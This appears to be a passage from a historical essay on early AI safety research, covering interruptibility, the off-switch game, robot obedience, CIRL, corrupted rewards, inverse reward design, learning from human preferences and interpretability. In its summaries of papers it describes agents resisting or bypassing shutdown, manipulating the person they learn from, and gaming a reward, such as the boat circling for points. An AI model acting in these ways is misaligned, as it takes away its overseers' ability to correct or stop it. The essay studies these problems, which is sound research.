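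Orseau and Armstrong began by changing what an interruption is. In their model, the operator leaves the agent's surroundings alone and temporarily takes over its choice of actions. If π(a) is the probability that the agent's own policy picks action a, and π_INT(a) is the probability under a substitute policy such as standing still, the agent takes action a with probability

θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

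Here, I is 1 when the operator has called for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the chance that the call takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the best policy for the uninterrupted task, even as θ approaches 1. Such an agent eventually acts as if people will never interrupt it again, however often they have done so before.

Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network that Lipton and colleagues later tested, already has this property because its estimates assume that the agent will take the best action next. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the warehouse robot steps outside, where carrying a box is worth 1, but half the time an operator makes it stand still, which is worth 0. Q-learning still values the step at 1. Sarsa averages the two outcomes to 0.5 and learns to prefer the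 0.6 it can earn indoors.

Sarsa needs only a small change. After an interruption, "Safe Sarsa" updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this version converges to the same behaviour as Q-learning.

The proofs require θ, the probability that a call for interruption takes effect, to stay below 1, because an agent that is always interrupted in some situation can never learn what to do there. One workable schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. With c = 1, θ is about 86 per cent after 1,000 steps and 93 per cent after a million. A smaller c makes interruption more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to learn. If an interruption fails, the operator can try again at the next step, which is probably good enough in a warehouse but not at the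 edge of a cliff. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover accidents that nobody can undo.

Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result for an ideal agent that learns to behave well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They presented it as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The result shows that great learning ability need not lead to resistance. But an agent that ignores interruptions has no reason to keep the button working, the same problem the construction machines had. It also could not prepare for a shutdown at two o'clock every morning, a case Orseau and Armstrong left for later work.

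### The Off-Switch Game

Four researchers at Berkeley took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which they presented at the AAAI ethics workshop in February 2017 and published at IJCAI that August. The paper argued that the 2015 model treated a button press as a random event. People press an off switch for a reason, so a machine can learn something about what they want from the press. The researchers drew on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a robot works for a person whose goals it has to discover.

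In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. A rational human permits the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

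E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the action when U is negative. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, and it leaves the switch alone only because this serves the human better.

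People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

The value of deferring falls to 2, the same as acting, when the human's error rate e is 0.4. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so the robot would do better by acting if the human was wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. In examples of this kind, the robot defers as long as the human's error rate is below the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the robot becomes more confident while the human stays equally fallible, it will eventually stop deferring.

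Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted this consequence and thought it was sometimes right. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. They modelled human error more realistically, with mistakes most common when little is at stake, and assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to defer is then

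σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

A large σ² means the robot is very uncertain, so uncertainty favours deference as long as the human's choices depend on what is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed the two assumptions it called typically unrealistic, one about the robot's beliefs and one about the human's errors. It showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the beliefs and the pattern of errors.

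Designers cannot make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would not know which actions to propose. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of available actions. Thorstad similarly complains that technical solutions to the shutdown problem as a whole impose a high "safety tax" on performance.

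### Should robots obey?

The off-switch result raised the question of whether robots should obey people at all. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell had asked "Should Robots Have Off Switches?" at the NIPS reliability workshop in Barcelona. Their later IJCAI paper with Anca Dragan, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), broadened the question to orders of every kind. It studied a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some by mistake. The robot has to work out the person's preferences from the orders themselves.

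Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that learns optimally and acts on what it has learned never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and does better if the person giving the orders is not perfectly rational. It can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best choice. For instance, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow but should not let a child turn on manual driving by accident.

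This assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people can care about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the person, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked some of those features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. For example, a cleaning robot with no concept of noise might treat an order to stop vacuuming at midnight as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features had a milder effect, as the robot obeyed more than necessary but could still learn.

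Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. A robot can estimate a person's preferences by choosing the ones that best explain the orders it has received. Such a robot should follow the person's first order if any possible preferences would make that order the best choice. It can therefore obey the first ten orders unconditionally and check, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had received no others. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

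### What changed on the way to the main tracks

The 2015 workshop paper already contained six theorems, so the accepted papers differed from it mainly in what they proved. Soares and colleagues proved that their construction had some good properties, then showed that it failed. Orseau and Armstrong gave a definition and proved that one well-known algorithm met it and another could be modified to do so. The Berkeley papers contained precise games with solutions, and simulations of what happened when the assumptions changed. The accepted papers were much closer to the "significant novel results" that ICML asked for in the same years.

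"The Off-Switch Game" opens with a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing wondered whether people could keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Orseau and Armstrong mention superintelligence in their introduction. Reviewers at both conferences accepted papers that openly stated this long-term concern, although neither paper's results depended on it.

The accepted papers addressed a narrower problem, however. They dealt mainly with the first of the four requirements for a corrigible system, and hardly at all with deception, broken safety measures or the systems an agent builds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work the question of whether a robot might manipulate the person it was learning from. "Corrigibility" was about an agent that has the wrong goal and does not care that it is wrong, whereas Orseau and Armstrong assumed a correct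 reward function, and the off-switch result assumed a robot with accurate beliefs about its own uncertainty.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) challenged this last assumption by considering a robot with a programming error it does not know about. The paper was presented at the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in February 2018. MIRI funded the work, which revived the 2015 objection to relying on uncertainty and quantified it.

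In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the bad outcome as +54. Nothing the human says can correct this, because the robot is uncertain about which case it is in but not about the formula. It takes the risky action and ignores an instruction to shut down. A faulty robot faces the bad outcome 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the expected value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so people would do better not to use the robot at all.

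If engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the button, the loss returns. Carey tried a simple form of utility indifference and found that it worked if the detour slightly lowered the robot's reward but failed if the detour slightly raised it.

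The test that Milli and colleagues proposed can also fail. Suppose a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It sees the human choose an action with that name every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then performs the bad action indefinitely.

Carey called the off-switch theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. He thought such a system could be described within the Berkeley framework, but he did not construct one. His objection seems sound to the extent that people want a shutdown button mainly in case the designers have made a mistake. The theorems still help show when a machine without such mistakes would cooperate.

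### When the human knows less than the machine

The Off-Switch Game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot may bypass the switch even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

In the main example, an assistant has code that should delete some files. The human knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

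| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the request. A human with the old system faces an average of −1 and refuses, while one with the new system faces an average of +2 and agrees, so the expected result is 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Running the old code contributes (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. When the assistant asks, the human can infer that the code is new and agrees only on the new system, which contributes 5/4 = 1.25, for a total of 1.75.

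An assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or letting the assistant send more messages, made the assistant defer less often. Better information never reduced the expected payoff as long as both played optimally, but it could change the best way to divide decisions between them.

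In these examples, the human gains when the assistant acts alone, so the assistant is not working against anyone. But the calculation depends on the assistant having the right payoffs. If its payoffs had Carey's sign error, the human would have no chance to stop it in the cases where it had learned not to ask.

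## How did learning human goals reach the main tracks?

Between February 2016 and December 2017, AAAI, NIPS and IJCAI published five papers on how a machine could find out what people want. These were related to the papers on shutdown, which were about whether a machine would accept correction.

All five papers drew on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Russell proposed it in 1998 and developed it with Andrew Ng. The conferences therefore probably had more reviewers who knew this subject than reviewers who had thought about off switches.

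In *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, Krakovna described three approaches to learning human goals. Russell wanted people to teach machines by demonstration. Owain Evans of Oxford wanted to correct for people often acting inconsistently. Paul Christiano wanted machines to need less human feedback. Each approach led to a paper at a leading conference.

### Learning from people who give in to temptation

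Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assumed that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Such a method would infer that someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit simply likes smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), a paper for AAAI's February 2016 conference, allowed for systematic errors from false beliefs and from preferences that change as a reward gets closer.

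They modelled the second error with hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form, a reward that arrives after d days is worth its amount divided by 1 + d. A person then prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only 110/2 = $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is about $3.44 and 100/31 is about $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

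In the paper's main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop that she passes just before she gets there. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Beth has similar tastes but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program calculates how probable the observed walk would be under many combinations of tastes, beliefs and strength of temptation.

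The program was then given three walks by one person, who went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, whereas a model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent said the person preferred the café. The researchers took this as agreement with the program, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split.

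A test with 120 people gave better support. They had already seen the walker choose the café on earlier days, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's and Beth's routes. Other participants, who lacked that background, more often suggested that the walker had a false belief or just preferred the shop. The program's explanations shifted in the same way. These results show that the program's inferences about temptation somewhat resemble people's, but they can't show that it finds a person's real preferences, because Alice and Beth are fictional.

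### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two further problems with learning from behaviour. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the person's reward function as its own and want coffee. The paper's remedy is to give the robot the fixed aim of obtaining reward for the human. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is not teaching it very well. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and let the robot try.

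They therefore described the situation as a game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which NIPS published in December 2016. It has two players, a human and a robot, and proceeds as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state of the world and a value θ, which stands for what the human wants. The human sees θ. The robot knows only how probable each value is.
2. Both players see the current state s and choose actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot.
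3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and see what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state, which depends on both actions, and the players choose again.

The players try to maximise the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The human teaches and the robot learns, though the rules require neither, because the robot can earn more reward for both of them once it knows more about θ.

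Planning for two players with different information is extremely hard in general, because each has to consider everything the other might have seen. In CIRL, the players' information differs only in θ, which let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a planning problem for a single imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees only what both players see and keeps a probability for every possible θ. At each step it gives the robot an action and the human a rule of the form "if you want this, do that". This planning problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning by someone who cannot see the whole state of the world.

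The number of hidden states in the POMDP is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, so a game with 100 world states and 10 values of θ has 1,000. The robot can also play optimally knowing only the current state and its own probabilities for θ, without remembering the whole history. But the coordinator still has to choose from a very large set of rules at every step. With five possible human actions and 10 values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly ten million.

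The reduction also assumes that somebody can tell the human how to play. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this clearly infeasible, but thought it might help train people to be better teachers. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later solved larger games. In one, a cook sometimes waits instead of adding an ingredient, because adding it might mislead the robot about the recipe. The paper still described the method as far from ready for real-world value alignment.

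### Why an expert may be a poor teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that an expert demonstration is not always the best one. In their example, a human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human values staples slightly more. An expert who thinks only about her own turn makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that expects expert behaviour infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

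Making one of each is the better choice whenever it beats two staples and 90 more:

1 + 50 > (2 + 90) × (1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446

The same reasoning about paperclips shows that making one of each remains better up to θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. An expert would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Still, it gives designers reason to expect experienced users to act in ways that a system built for expert demonstrations does not anticipate.

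Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea on a navigation task. For the first half of the time, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid, starting from the middle. The robot then moved on its own from a random place. The reward in each square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each strongest near a particular point on the map. The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights for each number of features and compared two kinds of demonstration.

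The expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. The instructive demonstrator also visited other good areas. Its program chose the path τ that maximised

reward along τ − η × (difference between τ and a typical path for that reward function)²

where the difference compares how much of each feature the two paths collect, and η sets the importance of teaching.

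The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, including regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true weights. The differences were significant (p < 0.0001), but that level is easy to reach with 500 simulated cases and does not show how large the benefit would be in practice. On the other two measures, which compared the inferred reward function with the true one, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10.

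Another test varied how competent the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path. None of these tests involved people, so the results do not show whether real users would teach this way.

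### Agents that influence what they learn

A machine that learns its goal while pursuing it may have an incentive to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong and Jan Leike examined this problem in "Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a paper at the reliability workshop in Barcelona. Krakovna reported that they also discussed ways to reduce this incentive.

Suppose a household robot does not know whether its owner wants it to cook dinner or lay the table. It gets a reward of 4 for cooking, which it does badly, and 10 for laying the table. If the owner is equally likely to want either, asking honestly gets the robot an average of 7. If it can phrase the question so that the owner always says "lay the table", it gets 10 by following an instruction it chose itself.

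Four years later, IJCAI published a fuller treatment. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) showed in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that such an agent might also refuse to learn, or make choices that are worse under every reward function it is considering. They defined two protections. A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent cannot steer it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. It is "uninfluenceable" if the agent learns its goal only by discovering facts about the world, such as what the owner wrote on a list that morning. They proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the range of possible environments is large enough.

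CIRL seems to avoid the problem because θ is set at random before the game starts, but real people may not have settled preferences for a robot to discover. In an online post, *When the AI closes a door, it opens a window*, Armstrong (2017) described a manipulation problem for methods like CIRL, in which the AI assumes people have access to a true reward function. Much of the debate about these papers took place in such posts and in conversation, outside peer review.

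### What if the reward signal is wrong?

An agent can receive false information even when it does not try to influence what it is taught. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game. It circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race but scored about 20 per cent higher than a boat that won. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* grouped this kind of mistake with faulty sensors and deliberate tampering as one problem, in which the reward the agent observes differs from the true reward.

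Everitt and co-authors including Krakovna, Orseau and Legg first proved that no agent can solve the problem without some assumption about the errors. They imagined a house robot that receives the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. For every possible world, there is a mirror world in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and the errors produce the same readings. The robot cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns 80 out of 100 in one, it earns 20 in the other.

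Limiting the number of faulty places is not enough to solve the problem. An ordinary agent observes the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, so it never sees evidence that the reading is false. Everitt and colleagues proved that in some environments of this kind, an agent that treats rewards only as evidence about the true reward can still lose almost all of the true reward available.

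The agent needs a way to check one place from another. If at most q places give false information, more than 2q separate views of a place are enough, because the majority must be right. With two faulty places, five views are enough. Stories about human life could provide such views, since people can tell a story about the shower in any room. Careful human evaluation could also provide them, if done in a laboratory the designers know is free of errors.

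CIRL is a borderline case by this standard. The robot sees what the human does in the current situation, so it learns mostly about places it can reach within a few steps. Researchers had informally debated at conferences whether CIRL agents were vulnerable to this kind of error. Everitt and colleagues constructed an example in which a robot misperceives the human's action in one place, concludes that the human likes it there, and stays forever. The example is more contrived than the shower example, and they accepted that CIRL agents might be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

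Where cross-checking is impossible, they recommended their threshold version of Taylor's quantilizer. They tested it on a small grid with one faulty square, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. With four good squares worth 0.9 each, a standard learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but actually earned 0.01, while the quantilizing agent earned up to 0.77. The theory assumes that good places are common, so the quantilizing agent did worse on a grid with only one good square. Its best result there was 0.38, and the threshold derived from the theory gave 0.05.

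IJCAI accepted a shorter version for its 2017 special track on AI and autonomy, so it is a main-track paper only in a broad sense. But it appeared in the conference proceedings, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites that version.

### Treating the designer's formula as evidence

The boat's designers had specified the wrong reward. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, proposed that a robot should treat a reward formula as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, rather than take it literally. NIPS published the paper in December 2017.

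In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training map has none. The robot assumes that she is reasonably good at her job, so that

probability that Alice writes formula w̃, if she really wants w ∝ exp(β × true value, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces on the training map)

The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. The robot then infers the probability of each w from her formula. A reward function that penalises lava and one that rewards it produce the same behaviour on a map without lava. Alice's formula therefore contains no information about lava, and the robot can recognise this.

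The robot also has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose its sample contains three equally likely values for a square of lava: −10, 0 and +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward would take a short cut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst value in its sample, so it counts lava as −10 and goes round.

They tested this in a simulation in which lava covered 5 per cent of the new map. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, and Alice's formula came from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. A robot using the new method still entered lava far less often than one that took the formula literally. Both robots did worse when Alice first trained a program to classify every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled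 lava as the target. For the robot using the new method, the inference was harder because Alice's formula now applied to the classifier's labels, which did not depend on the 50 numbers in a simple way.

The main drawback is excessive caution. *Inverse Reward Design* notes that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold, and suggests that it ask the designer instead. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed this into a series of questions in which the designer compares possible reward functions, and did substantially better in new environments. The original method also assumes that the true reward function is among those the robot considers, much as Milli and colleagues had in their work on obedience. Research on evidence that fits several reward functions continues, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability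 in Reward Learning* (2025) cites both *Inverse Reward Design* and the CIRL paper.

### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate or describe in a formula, but easy to recognise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people only to say which of two short video clips they preferred. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Legg and Dario Amodei. NIPS published the paper in the same month as the one on inverse reward design.

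Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and learns to maximise a predicted reward. The program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

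P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The Elo system for rating chess players similarly uses the difference between two ratings to estimate who will win. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, P is about 0.73. If the person chooses the second clip, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes 0.73 to about 0.71 and keeps the model from assigning any answer a probability of 0 or 1.

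The program trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, and chose questions about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This was meant to save human time, but in some tasks choosing questions at random worked better.

In eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons came close to one that received the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 comparisons the agent learned a good deal in most of them. In the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

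The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, whereas most of the earlier ones came from contractors who did not know how the method worked.

The most informative failure came when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent's own learning had led it into situations that the early clips did not cover, which is another case of distributional shift. People therefore have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

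Researchers had published versions of learning from comparisons since at least 2011, on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues claimed to be the first to show that it could work economically with the most advanced learning systems of the day. Their agents needed feedback on less than 1 per cent of their experience. For an Atari game, about five hours of labour cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. The team described the method as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences.

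Developers later used the same approach to train language models. People compare two answers to a request, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This reward model has the same weakness as the one used for Pong, and the 2026 paper "From Curiosity to Caution" tries to correct for it in best-of-N sampling.

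### Which long-term safety paper came first?

The answer depends on whether a paper has to state its long-term motive. These are the main candidates from 2016, with the papers that followed in 2017:

| Date | Conference | Paper | Connection with long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | AAAI | Evans and colleagues, on inconsistent people | Grant from the Future of Life Institute |
| June 2016 | UAI | Orseau and Armstrong, on interruption | Mentions superintelligence in its introduction |
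| June 2016 | UAI | Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, on the grain of truth problem | Two authors at MIRI |
| December 2016 | NIPS | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, on CIRL | Cites Bostrom on the future of AI |
| December 2016 | NIPS | Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, on safe exploration | On Krakovna's list of relevant papers |
| August 2017 | IJCAI | Papers on the off switch, obedience and corrupted rewards | The first opens with Turing's remarks on intelligent machines |
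| December 2017 | NIPS | Papers on inverse reward design and human preferences | Both refer to the problem of aligning AI with human values |

The AAAI paper is the earliest. Its authors received funding from an institute concerned with extreme risks, but their examples are social networks, music services and travel planning, so a reviewer could have accepted it without thinking about long-term safety.

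*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) has an even weaker claim to belong here. It solved a puzzle about players who learn to predict one another. Each player must start by giving some probability to the strategy that the other really uses. But the best reply to a set of strategies is often more complicated than any strategy in the set, so two players who both reply optimally may each use a strategy to which the other gave no probability.

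The paper constructs a set that contains every strategy a computer can carry out, as well as the best replies. The construction relies on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random. The work may help in reasoning about machines that predict each other, but its introduction and discussion don't mention safety.

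MIRI researchers had published earlier work on these oracles in 2015, at specialist meetings on logic and on artificial general intelligence. UAI's peer reviewers missed some faults in the 2016 version. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, credit it as the first solution but say its statement and proof were not fully correct for the original problem, in which the players know the game. Leike and Taylor co-wrote the 2025 paper.

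Safe exploration is a different case, because engineers have long wanted it for practical reasons. The NIPS paper by Turchetta and colleagues gives an algorithm that explores an unknown environment without getting into situations it cannot reverse. Robust control, which designs controllers that still work when the model of a machine is somewhat wrong, is decades older than the debate about superintelligence. Krakovna was right that such work is relevant to long-term safety. But if relevance were enough, the first paper would date from long before 2015, and answering the question would not show when conferences began to accept the long-term concern.

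"Safely Interruptible Agents", by Orseau and Armstrong, appears to be the first of these papers to address a long-term problem and describe it as one. The CIRL paper followed six months later and appears to be the first to do so at NIPS or ICML, the two large machine learning conferences. Neither is certain to be first, because earlier authors may have had the same concern but left it out of their papers.

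## What did safety researchers share with interpretability researchers?

Researchers who worked on learning human goals tried to give machines better objectives. Interpretability researchers were also concerned with flawed objectives, but they assumed that an objective would often leave something out, and wanted people to be able to see what a model had learned from it. Several researchers worked on both subjects, and the interpretability workshops at ICML and NIPS also drew people interested in fairness, law and medicine. But very little of the work presented there was about systems more capable than those of the day.

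### Two years of meetings

The Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning met at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. Been Kim of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence organised it with Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM. Their summary in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) covers models that people can read, visual tools, and ways of interpreting models whose workings people cannot follow ("black boxes"). It does not mention safety. The first reliability workshop took place on the same day in a different building, so nobody could attend both in full.

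The workshops clashed again in Barcelona on 9 December 2016, when Kim, Andrew Wilson and William Herlands held "Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems" at the same time as the second reliability workshop. They wrote in their NIPS abstract that they hoped people who could understand a model would learn about the world from it. For example, someone who understood how a model predicted crime might find out what drives crime and design better policy. Maya Gupta spoke about building common sense into models, for instance by requiring that a house's predicted price never fall as its size increases, all else being equal. Other talks covered brain scans and tools for inspecting training data.

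The ICML workshop met again in Sydney in August 2017. ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2017) lists Kim, Varshney, Tony Jebara and Bernhard Schölkopf as panellists and Adrian Weller, a co-organiser of the reliability workshops, as moderator.

NIPS held a symposium on interpretability in December 2017. Its abstract, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (NIPS), reuses the crime example but adds "safe AI" and AI ethics to the list of related subjects. It also argues that makers of self-driving cars need ways to understand the cars' "rare but costly mistakes". The organisers were therefore using the vocabulary of safety within a year, but the papers hardly used it. The symposium's proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017), list 25 papers, none of which has "safety" or "alignment" in its title. Their subjects include stress in plants, the Amazon catalogue and holes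 drilled in manufactured parts.

### The asthma rule

Speakers at these meetings repeatedly cited a medical case that Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research had described at a NIPS workshop in 2015. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) explains that in the mid-1990s, he and his colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions.

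The team also trained a less accurate model that consisted of readable rules. It learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors attributed this to the prompt and often intensive care that asthmatics received. These patients might have lost that care if the model had decided whom to send home. Nobody could check whether the neural network had learned the same rule, but the team assumed that it had, and used logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, on patients instead of the network.

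Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later returned to pneumonia with a generalised additive model. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each input:

risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart disease) + …

A person can plot each contribution, see whether it makes sense and change it. More elaborate versions add terms for pairs of inputs. Caruana reported that the new model was as accurate as the old neural networks. It also showed that patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain seemed to be at lower risk, probably for the same reason as the asthmatics. Neither pattern had appeared in the rules, so correcting the neural network only for asthma would have left two similar dangers in place.

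Caruana advised keeping such inputs rather than deleting them, then looking at what the model had learned from them and editing the result. He recommended the same approach for race and gender. This is sensible because other inputs, such as a patient's medication, could carry much of the same information as a deleted one. A constraint like Gupta's could also have prevented the asthma rule, but only if someone had thought to impose it beforehand.

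The model was trained to predict who would die under the hospital's existing care, but doctors needed to know who would die without that care. An insurance company could safely use the same prediction to set its prices. The mistake is therefore similar to badly specifying a reward, a problem that safety researchers were studying.

### Lipton's critique

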